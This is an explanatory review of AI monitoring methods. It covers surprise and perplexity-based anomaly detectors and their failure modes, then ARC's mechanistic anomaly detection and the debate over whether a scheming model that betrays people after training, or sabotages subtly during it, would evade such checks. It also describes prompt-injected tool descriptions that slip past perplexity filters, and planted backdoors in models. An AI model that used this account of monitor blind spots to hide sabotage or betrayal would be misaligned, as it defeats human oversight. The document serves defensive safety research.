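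*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, it listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as damage. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs, most often when a request was ambiguous, such as when two emails matched the user's description and the model forwarded one without asking. The test checks changes against a fixed list and makes no forecasts, so a better predictor wouldn't alter the score. But it doesn't measure how much harm a change does, so forwarding the wrong lunch invitation counts the same as leaking a contract.

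## Treating surprise as a sign of danger

Surprise-based monitors score an AI's actions by how improbable they are according to a predictor, without measuring their consequences. These monitors are appealing because nobody has to list the dangers in advance, so a monitor that flags anything unusual might catch misbehaviour its designers never thought of.

*Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) describes a general method. The monitor calculates how surprising an observation is under a specified model, then estimates the probability that the model would produce something at least as surprising. It raises an alarm if that probability is below a threshold, such as one in a thousand.

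The monitor needs that comparison because any detailed behaviour is improbable. Surprise in bits is a base-2 logarithm, so each extra bit means half the probability. If an AI names a file with 20 random binary digits, every possible name has a probability of about one in a million and a surprise of 20 bits. A fixed threshold of 10 bits would flag every name, whereas the comparison flags none because all the names are equally surprising.

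### Normal operation and the current run

*Novelty or Surprise?* notes that surprise always depends on a model or context. People often confuse two predictors that a monitor could use. A model of normal operation estimates how often an AI does something when it is working properly, usually from past runs that people have checked. A forecaster of the current run estimates what the AI will do next from all available evidence, including any plan the AI has written down.

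Suppose an AI is tidying a company's files and plans to delete the backups. In 1,000 trusted runs, no AI has done this. A common rule estimates the probability of something that happened k times in n cases as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which here gives about 0.001. Under the normal model, the surprise of deleting the backups is about 10 bits. A forecaster with access to the plan gives the deletion a probability of 0.99, so its surprise is about 0.015 bits.

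The AI might instead drop its plan at the last moment and finish the job properly, as happens in 90 percent of normal runs. The forecaster gave all outcomes other than the deletion a total probability of 0.01, so finishing the job properly would have a surprise of at least 6.6 bits.

| What the AI does | Surprise under the normal model (bits) | Surprise under the forecaster (bits) |
|---|---|---|
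| Deletes the backups as planned | 10 | 0.015 |
| Drops the plan and finishes properly | 0.15 | at least 6.6 |

Using the forecaster inverts the ranking, and the monitor raises an alarm when the AI behaves well. A perfect forecaster would be surprised only by chance events that nobody can predict. A truly random file name would still score 20 bits, while a theft the AI had carefully planned would score almost nothing.

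Surprise also differs from risk in how it depends on probability. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define an AI's risk as its expected harm, the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. As a harmful outcome becomes more likely, it adds more to the risk but becomes less surprising. Their proposed monitoring system uses surprise only to start an inquiry, in which it estimates whether the data, the hardware or the model could account for the unexpected behaviour.

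Better knowledge has the opposite effect on a model of normal operation. After 100,000 trusted runs without a deletion, the estimated probability of one falls to about 0.00001 and the surprise rises to 16.6 bits. A harmless action that occurs in 5 percent of runs stays at about 4.3 bits however many runs there are, so the gap widens. But a harmless action that is as rare as the deletion, such as restoring files after a fire, gets the same high score, because even a perfect model of normal operation measures only how rare an action is.

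A normal model can also become a forecaster unintentionally, if engineers give it the AI's plans to improve its predictions or retrain it on recent logs that contain unnoticed harm. If the AI deletes the backups in each of the next 100 runs, retraining on those runs raises the estimate to 101/1,102, or 0.09, and lowers the surprise from 10 bits to 3.4. The designers therefore have to decide what information the model may use. It probably needs the user's request, since deleting backups is normal when the user has asked for it, but it shouldn't have access to what the AI has decided to do.

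### Predicting better than people do

Research on reading shows that a model can get better at predicting text while getting worse at estimating what people find unexpected. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists compare their reading times with how improbable a language model rates each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that early studies found more accurate language models matched reading times better, but that from about 2022, studies of more powerful models found the reverse.

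Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of modern size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. With more training, their predictions of reading times got worse even as they got better at predicting text. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) likewise found the best match to reading times in models that behave like n-gram models, which predict each word from only the few before it.

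Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to memory. A child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers have trained some models on 15 trillion. Such a model easily predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a fact many readers don't know. It also has a near-perfect record of the text so far. When a passage is repeated, language models can give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people don't speed up nearly as much as they would if they remembered it word for word.

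These experiments didn't involve safety monitors, but a language model reading an AI's transcript has the same ability to use earlier text. If the transcript contains a plan to delete the backups, the model will probably predict the deletion easily. A person who skimmed the same transcript might still be shocked. As language models improve, a monitor's surprise could become a better substitute for a human reviewer's at first, and then a worse one.

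### A predictor that is nearly certain and slightly wrong

A predictor can also raise too many alarms as it becomes more confident. Suppose a nightly backup takes 60 minutes on average, but the monitor's forecast is a bell curve centred on 61. As in the toy model's formula for KL divergence, a bias of b gives the forecast an average extra surprise of

b²/2σ²,

compared with an unbiased forecast of the same width. The formula uses natural logarithms, so dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. With a forecast error σ of 10 minutes, the one-minute bias costs 0.007 bits. With σ at 1 minute it costs 0.7 bits, and with σ at 0.1 minutes it costs 72 bits.

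The bias stays the same throughout, and only the predictor's stated certainty changes. If the monitor raises an alarm at 10 bits above the surprise of the most likely value, any deviation larger than 3.7σ will trigger it. When σ is 0.1 minutes, a backup more than 22 seconds early or late is enough. Smaller errors can also add up. At 0.7 bits per reading, a monitor that sums surprise over 100 readings would accumulate the same 72 bits.

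A calibrated width, one that matches the predictor's actual errors, would prevent this. If the true durations have a spread of f and the predictor has a bias of b, the average surprise is lowest when the width σ satisfies σ² = f² + b². A predictor with a one-minute bias should therefore never use a width much smaller than a minute, however regular the backups are.

A monitor can also be overconfident because it learned from too narrow a range of normal cases. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, gave game-playing agents and simulated robots a detector that compares the agent's prediction of its next state with the state it observes. Its false alarm rate was at most 1 percent in familiar environments. It almost perfectly distinguished normal play from some changes, such as cars becoming invisible in an Atari game, but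 did little better than chance when a four-legged robot's joints became looser or stiffer.

In another test, an agent had learned to cross a room from left to right through a door, and had little experience of the far side. The team had made the goal stop working, but the detector flagged the unfamiliar view beyond the door instead, and its accuracy was 0.49. When the team also trained the agent from the right-hand side, accuracy rose to 0.91 because the model of normal operation now included that harmless view.

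This detector draws on Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes a predictor's beliefs. The usual example is a television showing static. Every new frame is improbable, so ordinary surprise stays high, but a viewer soon stops learning from the frames and Bayesian surprise falls to zero. A forecaster already certain of an AI's plan likewise learns nothing when the AI carries it out, so Bayesian surprise would miss a foreseen harm too.

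### The dark room

If surprise is a sign of danger, an AI whose goal is to keep surprise low might seem safe. The free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things do something like this. A standard objection is that an animal trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* recounts the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that the limited appeal of this choice shows there is more to perception and action than reducing surprise.

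How surprising a state is depends on the model that defines surprise. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes an environment that is predictable in itself from one that fits an agent's own model. Evolution and experience give animals beliefs about the states they will be in, including an aversion to hunger and thirst. Being shut in a dark room is very surprising given those beliefs, so an animal that minimises surprise will try to get out.

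This answers the objection, but the answer depends mostly on what the AI believes. An AI with a fixed model in which backups exist and users get answers would have a reason to preserve the backups and answer the users. But if the model keeps learning from experience, a long enough stay in the dark room could teach the AI to expect darkness, and it would no longer have a reason to leave.

Even with a fixed model, an AI could lower its surprise by controlling its surroundings. If users sometimes make unexpected requests, it could stop them from making any. Impact penalties can create the same incentive to prevent change.

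### Images that models found too probable

Experiments on images suggest that enough data and a good learning method may not be sufficient to model normal operation. Researchers trained models to estimate the probability of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. The models often assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had been trained on.

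The usual measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow, one of these image models. In about 94 percent of pairs, Glow gave the house number a lower surprise score than the ordinary photograph. Other methods scored above 0.9 on the same task, so the two collections weren't hard to tell apart.

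Kim and colleagues review several proposed explanations. Simple images tend to get high probabilities, much as they compress into small files. The models may also learn how neighbouring pixels resemble each other, which tells them little about what an image shows. In other explanations, the estimated probabilities are wrong, and a better model would presumably fix them.

### What a perfect model leaves open

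Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem can persist even when a model matches the true distribution exactly. They also propose the principle that, with unlimited data and capacity, whether a method classifies something as an anomaly shouldn't depend on how that thing is described, as long as each description contains the same information.

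Surprise violates this principle for continuous quantities, such as sizes and times. A predictor gives such a quantity a density, or probability per unit, and the density depends on the unit. If x is the original description and z = f(x) is the new one, the change-of-variables formula is

p(z) = p(x)/|f′(x)|,

where f′(x) is the rate at which z changes with x. Stretching part of the scale spreads the same probability over a longer interval, so the density there falls. With several variables, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant takes the place of f′(x) and measures how much the volume changes.

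Suppose the sizes of an AI's uploads average 1 megabyte and have a density of e⁻ˣ per megabyte. We could instead describe each upload by the logarithm of its size, or by the fraction of uploads that are smaller than it:

| Upload | Density by size | Density by logarithm of size | Density by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 megabytes | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 5 megabytes | 0.0067 | 0.034 | 1 |

Even with a perfect model, switching from upload size to its logarithm changes the anomaly from the large upload to the small one, although anyone can convert one measurement into the other.

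The last column describes each upload by its rank, which gives a uniform distribution. Every value then has the same density, so all uploads are equally surprising and the detector cannot use surprise to tell them apart. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar map exists for any number of variables under weak assumptions. It replaces each variable with its rank among cases that agree on the earlier variables.

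This result also applies to a typicality test that other researchers had proposed for the image problem. The test accepts points whose surprise is close to the average and rejects those with too much or too little. It rejects points with too little because, in distributions with many variables, the least surprising point can be far from nearly all samples. For example, with a thousand independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, the centre has the highest density and so the least surprise, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away from it. After the map to a uniform distribution, every point has exactly the average surprise, so every point passes.

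Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, within broad limits, a change of description can give the points any densities. They stretch or squeeze one variable until the density at each point equals the chosen score. Requiring the new description to have the same overall distribution doesn't solve the problem, because with two or more variables they can still make any normal point and any outlier trade places. They map the distribution to a uniform one, twist a small region so that the two points swap, and then reverse the map. The twist leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, so reversing the map restores the original distribution.

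Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody normally designs data to confuse a detector in this way. But cameras and file formats also determine how data is represented, and nobody chose those representations with anomalies in mind. In Le Lan and Dinh's example, which uses ordinary pixel colours, most pixels are nearly black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. People looking at the image pick out the white pixels. However, the white pixels are almost all the same shade, while the black ones are spread over a thousand times as many shades, so both have the same density. The detector therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, which are hard to see.

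These proofs rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that surprise usually fails. Kim and colleagues tested a simple surprise-based detector on 47 tabular (spreadsheet-like) datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.86, the highest of the 14 methods compared, and they rarely saw the reversal that occurs with images. They attribute the difference to tables having fewer and less closely related variables. Most of their datasets had fewer than 100 variables, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. A monitor that tracks a few dozen well-chosen facts about an AI's behaviour may therefore do better than one that scores every detail.

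Language models assign probabilities to discrete tokens, so stretching a scale can't change their scores. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar choice remains about which cases to treat as the same. Suppose an AI emails someone outside the company in one run in ten, but emails one particular address in only one run in a million. An email to that address has a surprise of 3.3 bits if the monitor groups all outside addresses together, and 20 bits if it treats each address separately. Even perfect predictions wouldn't determine which grouping, or coarse-graining, to use.

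One remedy is to use a density ratio, which divides an observation's probability density under the normal model by its density under a background model of where anomalies come from. Changing how observations are described doesn't affect this ratio, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor. But building the background model requires guessing what anomalies look like, so the monitor no longer covers dangers that nobody has imagined.

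In the backup example, suppose a dangerous AI would delete the backups half the time. The deletion is then 500 times as likely in a dangerous run as in a normal one. Restoring files after a fire might have a probability of 0.001 in both kinds of run. It would then be no evidence of danger, although it is as surprising under the normal model as the deletion, at 10 bits. If only one run in 100,000 is dangerous, a deletion raises the odds of danger to about 1 in 200, which is high enough for a reviewer to act on.

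### Tests on text

Perplexity is a standard measure of how surprising a text is. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so fluent, ordinary writing has a low perplexity. *AP-OOD* (2026) used perplexity with Pythia-160M, a small language model, to detect unfamiliar kinds of text. The AUROC was 0.99 for Twitter posts, 0.65 for posts from the forum 4chan, and 0.48 for a set of reports, where guessing would score 0.5.

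Attackers often write fluently. Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, studied software tools whose descriptions contain hidden instructions meant to hijack any AI that reads them. They set a perplexity filter's threshold using 63 harmless descriptions, aiming for a 1 percent false alarm rate, then tested it on 377 poisoned descriptions and another 63 harmless ones. The filter let all 440 through. The malicious instructions were in natural English, so they didn't stand out.

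Song and colleagues had more success with a language model that compared each tool's description with a summary of its code. It missed 3.5 percent of the attacks but wrongly flagged 12.7 percent of the harmless tools. The perplexity filter used Vicuna-13B, an old and fairly weak model. A stronger model might assign even lower perplexity to fluent instructions, so switching to one may not improve the filter.

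A perplexity filter can even flag harmless prompts and pass harmful ones. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports that handwritten jailbreak prompts tend to have low perplexity and harmless prompts fairly high perplexity. The detectors in *Detecting the Machine* (2026) deliberately use a similar reversal. They treat low perplexity as a sign that an AI wrote the text, because older language models such as GPT-2 assign lower perplexity to AI-written text than to human writing. A mail filter that equated surprise with danger might therefore rate a polished AI-written scam as safer than a hurried note from a colleague.

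### Tests on behaviour

Monitors of behaviour have had mixed results. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for silent failures, in which an AI agent leaves a customer-service task undone without any error message. They built their picture of normal operation from 64 successful runs and scored 660 runs by their distance from it. They also tried simpler signals and asked another language model to judge each run:

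| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the agent's internal states from normal | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Rarity of the run's structure | 0.619 |
| Distance of the text from normal | 0.551 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.433 |

Counting steps worked better than measuring how unusual the text was. In a separate comparison, the text score's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different language model played the customer, so the score partly depended on which model played that role. The internal signal was robust to that change, but its AUROC fell to 0.624 on failures that left no tool errors. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs people should review first, because most of its alarms will be false when failures are rare.

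In most of these failures, the AI gave up. Only 11 percent of the failed runs that the team checked contained an action that made the goal unreachable. The results are therefore better evidence about finding incomplete work than about catching an AI that does harm.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) presents a learned diagram of the steps that coding agents normally take. A score combining several kinds of departure from the diagram detected failed runs with an AUROC of 0.747 on one set of runs and 0.653 on another. The rate at which the diagram rejected a run's steps was much less useful on its own, with AUROCs of 0.563 and 0.406. Agents can evidently fail while taking steps that are individually normal.

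An agent's own probabilities are an even less promising source of alarms, because the agent has inside knowledge of the behaviour it is predicting. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar et al., 2026) tested three language models as agents on airline, retail and telecom tasks. A standard measure of token uncertainty predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.65. Agents often got stuck in loops or misused tools while their token probabilities suggested confidence. Adding checks for repetition, and for mismatches between actions and their results, raised the AUROC to between 0.67 and 0.81.

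The choice of which surprise to count can matter as much as how well the monitor predicts. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model on simulated records of ordinary office workers, then scored each worker's day by the model's average surprise. Each record listed the worker's role and personality scores as well as what they did. Scoring the whole record gave an AUROC of 0.663 for detecting days of misconduct. Counting only the surprise at the worker's behaviour raised it to 0.843, with the same model and predictions. The full score had partly measured how unusual the person was, which could lead an employer to investigate people for being different.

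*Hodoscope* (2026) summarises the actions of two groups of AI agents and shows reviewers which actions are much more common in one group than in the other, so it doesn't need an absolute definition of normal behaviour. For example, comparing a powerful model with a weaker one trained without reinforcement learning can reveal that the powerful model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Like a density ratio, this comparison cancels out behaviour that is rare in both groups, but it would also cancel out misbehaviour that both groups share.

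## Checking whether behaviour has its usual explanation

Surprise-based monitors look at how unusual an output is, so they can miss an ordinary-looking output that a system produced in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation led by Paul Christiano, has proposed checking the reasons behind an output instead. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu, introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

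Cameras film the diamond, and an AI model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. In a set of trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. But a robber could take the diamond between two frames of video and leave a fake that looks the same. The model would predict the same picture, and better predictions wouldn't help someone who sees only the picture tell whether the diamond is still there.

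In mechanistic anomaly detection, the evaluator first finds an explanation, π, of why the model predicts a steady picture in the trusted cases. If the model simulates physics, π might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts the same picture in a new case, the evaluator then checks whether π still applies. It doesn't apply to the robbery, where the atoms changed and the picture stayed the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

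The check flags any input that the model handles in a new way, even if the input looks innocent. A strange input passes if the model handles it in the usual way. ARC hopes the same check could catch a model that tells the truth in training only to avoid correction and starts lying once people rely on it.

### When an explanation covers everything

A very small circuit shows how this method depends on a limited explanation. Suppose the circuit outputs TRUE, meaning "the diamond will appear on camera", if either A or B is true. A means the diamond will stay in the vault, and B means someone will tamper with the cameras. In all the trusted cases, A is true and B is false.

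The explanation "the output is TRUE because A is true" doesn't cover a new case where only B is true, so the evaluator flags that case. But a full record of the computation would also explain the trusted cases. It would include the rule "A or B", which covers tampering too, so the evaluator would flag nothing. For a neural network, the full record is its weights and the arithmetic done with them, which accounts for every output the network could produce.

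ARC wants explanations to be small, and *Competing with sampling* requires the length of the explanation π to be at most proportional to the number of parameters in the model. This rules out a table of the model's answers to every possible input, but not a copy of its weights. A short explanation could also just state the one number it is meant to help calculate. To prevent this, ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the model.

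### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a better measure than length. ARC uses "heuristic explanation" for an argument that assumes the parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone finds more structure. Its quality depends on

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

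The first term counts how many things in the explanation happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know the explanation. Both are in bits, so they can be added, and a lower total is better.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves use the same inputs and meet at a final gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

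| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is treated as equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so encoding a TRUE takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces this to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per output.

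The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern. Describing it takes 15 bits and raises the probability of TRUE only to 0.78, so the total hardly changes. With another 7 bits, we can add that every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and every OR matches an AND. The bottom half must then always output the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

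A record of all 256 runs would also leave no surprise about the outputs. But the record itself takes 256 bits, because it lists every TRUE result without giving a reason for any of them, so it is no better than having no explanation. ARC does accept a record like this, in the form of a lookup table, when a network has memorised a set of unrelated facts and no shorter explanation exists.

The same bit counting can keep tampering out of the explanation of the "A or B" circuit. If B is never true in the trusted cases, describing it adds bits and explains nothing, so the explanation with the lowest total number of bits leaves it out. This changes if the trusted set is contaminated. Suppose that 1 percent of the trusted cases secretly involve tampering, that describing B takes 8 bits, and that leaving B out adds one bit for each of these cases. With 500 trusted cases, leaving B out adds only 5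 bits, so the explanation with the lowest total still omits it. With 1,000 cases, leaving it out adds 10 bits, so the explanation with the lowest total includes tampering and the evaluator stops flagging it. More data can therefore make the monitor worse, even though it makes the explanation more complete.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

ARC's 2022 post describes a way to flag tampering even when the full explanation of the behaviour includes tampering. The evaluator chooses a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad cause. Any part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour is "plausibly good". The evaluator flags a new case if at least one plausibly good part doesn't cover it.

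Suppose the diamond appears on camera for three reasons:

- In 95 percent of trusted cases, nobody tries to steal it.
- In 4.99 percent, guards stop a thief.
- In 0.01 percent, someone tampers with the cameras.

If ε is 0.1 percent, the evaluator can leave tampering out of its explanation and still explain more than 99.9 percent of the cases, so it flags tampering. It can't leave out the guards, so it doesn't flag a case where they stop a thief. But if the guards had stopped a thief in only 0.05 percent of trusted cases, the evaluator would flag their success too.

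The method also depends on how finely the evaluator may divide an explanation. ARC warns against letting it cherry-pick individual cases, because it could then always keep the trusted cases and drop the new one, and so would flag every new case. A full record of the computation therefore makes the monitor useless, since the evaluator flags nothing if it has to accept the record whole and flags every new case if it can split the record into single cases.

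### The dispute over deceptive reasoning

Christiano also published the post on the Alignment Forum (paulfchristiano, 2022), where Vikrant Varma objected that a deceptive model's scheming could help produce its good behaviour in training, for example because the model had read ARC's post. The scheming would then be part of the explanation π, and a later betrayal would count as normal.

Christiano replied with the example of a model that decides whether to tell the truth or turn on people. In training, it always decides to tell the truth. An evaluator could replace that decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still explain all the training behaviour. If the model later decides to lie, the simplified explanation no longer covers its output, so the evaluator flags it. The full explanation may include the scheming, as long as a simpler one works for the trusted cases and fails for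 the new one.

This answers Varma's example, but only if the model almost never acts on a different decision in the trusted cases. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, raises this problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A deceptive model may have already committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training. If it did so in 0.5 percent of trusted cases and ε is 0.1 percent, the fixed answer leaves more unexplained than ε allows. The evaluator then has to keep the model's real decision in the explanation, and that decision also accounts for a later betrayal. Raising ε to 1 percent would fix this, but the evaluator would then flag any legitimate reason that accounts for less than 1 percent of the trusted cases.

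Matolcsi also argues that a schemer might betray people for its usual reason, since it always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run. Christiano's method would still catch the betrayal if the evaluator could isolate the decision to be honest and hold it fixed. Nobody has an algorithm that does this for a real model, so the dispute is still open.

Ramana Kumar raised a different objection in the comments. The explanation describes the model's internal circuits, and the model's idea of a diamond staying in place may not match ours. The usual circuits might then produce the usual prediction even though the diamond was gone. Christiano doubted this could happen and asked for a concrete example, but accepted that the question was hard to settle without a precise definition of an explanation.

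### Good plans with unusual reasons

The method can also be too sensitive. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever new defence is an unusual reason for the diamond to be safe, and ARC acknowledges that the evaluator may find this as suspicious as tampering. The commenter Vaniver considered this the typical case, because people will want AI to do new things, such as cure a cancer that nobody has cured. Christiano answered that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can be healthy for a new one.

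To distinguish a new defence that worked from a robber who fooled the sensor, ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody came or a new defence worked, both sensors give good readings because the diamond is safe. A robber has to fool each sensor separately. The evaluator would therefore look for the earliest shared cause of the two readings and check whether it was the usual one.

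Matolcsi describes a related proposal based on the idea that half-finished tampering tends to look inconsistent. If we delete half the actions in an honest plan, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will still agree. If we delete half the actions in a plan to tamper, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty vault. However, the test would wrongly flag an honest AI that was defending the cameras from a robber who wanted to tamper with them, because deleting half of its actions would also make the cameras disagree.

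### Experiments with "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler versions of the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each of two language models to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names associated with a character called Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 names associated with Bob.

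Their detectors learned what each model's internal activity looked like on easy questions with four of the Alice names. They then had to distinguish Alice's reasoning from Bob's on hard questions with new names. The table gives the average AUROC across the detectors for some of the tasks, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
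| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked for every model and task. Among those that learned only from trusted data, the best averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. The best Mistral detector scored 0.860 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, so it was detecting something other than the answer. It may have been partly detecting the names, since detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version with only one name for each character.

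Llama, the more capable model, had lower scores. This could be because capability makes anomalies harder to detect, but Llama had also often learned Bob's behaviour less thoroughly, which left less to detect. Johnston and colleagues don't draw a general conclusion from one pair of models, and they cite earlier work in which detection was easier in larger models. Their detectors only checked for unusual internal activity and didn't explain any behaviour, so they are a rough substitute for what ARC proposed.

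### Attribution to trusted samples

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) come closer to testing explanations. They ask how well a small set of trusted samples accounts for a model's behaviour on a new input. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its error on the trusted samples and on the new input, treating the model's own answer as correct. If the errors rise and fall together, the model probably uses the same internal mechanisms for both. If they don't, the detector flags the new input.

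For example, a model may recognise most aeroplanes by features such as wings, so damaging its wing detector affects its answers on all of those images. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model answer "aeroplane" whenever an image contains a small checkerboard. Damaging the wing detector hardly affects this answer.

The team tested this on image models with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. Their score rises when a defence blocks attacks and falls when it reduces the model's accuracy, so doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. When attackers had altered 5 percent of the training data, the method averaged 0.93 and the best rival 0.83. At 0.1 percent, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose each detector's alarm threshold to give the best score.

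In one language model, the backdoor produced a hostile reply if the user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The new method detected it with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best competing method. When the team trained another model to hide its backdoor from detectors that read internal activity, the new method scored 1.000 and the best of those detectors scored 0.910.

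Here the trusted set limits what counts as explained, and contamination seems less of a problem than in the surprise accounting example. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5 percent of the trusted samples contained the same backdoor. One reason may be that the usual score averages the correlation over all trusted samples, so if 5 percent match an anomaly perfectly and the rest don't match it at all, the score is only 0.05.

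The team's theory of why the method works assumes that a hidden mechanism mostly uses parts of the model that normal behaviour doesn't need. This is reasonable for a backdoor added by an attacker. It may not be true of the case ARC most wants to catch, a deceptive model that uses the same knowledge and planning to help people and to betray them. The method also needs much more computing than competing methods, and the team hasn't yet studied how well it works as models grow.

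### Estimating rare behaviour

In 2026, ARC published an overview by one of its researchers, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on using explanations to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and hopes to train models to lower that estimate.

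Testing a model on random inputs is a poor way to find very rare behaviour. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million samples in total.

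*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this problem in small language models. ARC has since aimed to match or beat random sampling with "mechanistic" estimates, which are made without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a model takes 20-bit inputs, and an uninformative explanation gives a default estimate of 0 for its average output. If the model outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, sampling gives an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until someone finds a reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

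ARC has reached this goal for one simple kind of network, a wide multilayer perceptron with random weights. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) starts with statistics such as the averages and correlations of the inputs, then calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that this sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also reports that, with about as much computation as 10,000 samples require, the method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in a million to within 30 percent.

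These networks are untrained, and the method doesn't yet work on trained ones. AIcrowd, which is running a public contest with ARC to improve the method, calls trained networks "remarkably hard" and notes that the current techniques break down as networks get deeper. ARC has announced at least 100,000 dollars in contest prizes.

### Whether more capability helps

ARC's documents state the limit that mechanistic anomaly detection depends on. Explanations must be small, the evaluator must be able to leave parts out, and bad causes must be rare in the trusted cases. The documents don't say how to choose ε for a real model or how to divide its explanation into parts, so nobody can yet measure the limit.

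More accurate forecasts don't undermine this method the way they undermine an impact penalty. A model that can predict exactly what the cameras will show after a robbery must in some way represent the robbery, which gives the evaluator something to find. Christiano conjectures that whenever a computation can reach the same result by two clearly different mechanisms, there is an efficient way to tell them apart. For example, a few numbers that aren't prime, such as 561, pass one simple test for primes, but a small change to the test exposes them. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* warns that if there is no efficient way to tell safe plans from tampering, people couldn't train an AI to distinguish them even with perfectly labelled examples.

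Greater capability weakens this check if the model improves faster than the evaluator's explanations. Arguments from cryptography suggest that extracting everything a fully trained model knows from its weights could be infeasible. ARC therefore plans to update the explanation at every step of training, so that each new fact the model learns also becomes available to the evaluator. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano estimates a less than 50 percent chance that such explanations are practical to find, and about a 10 percent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

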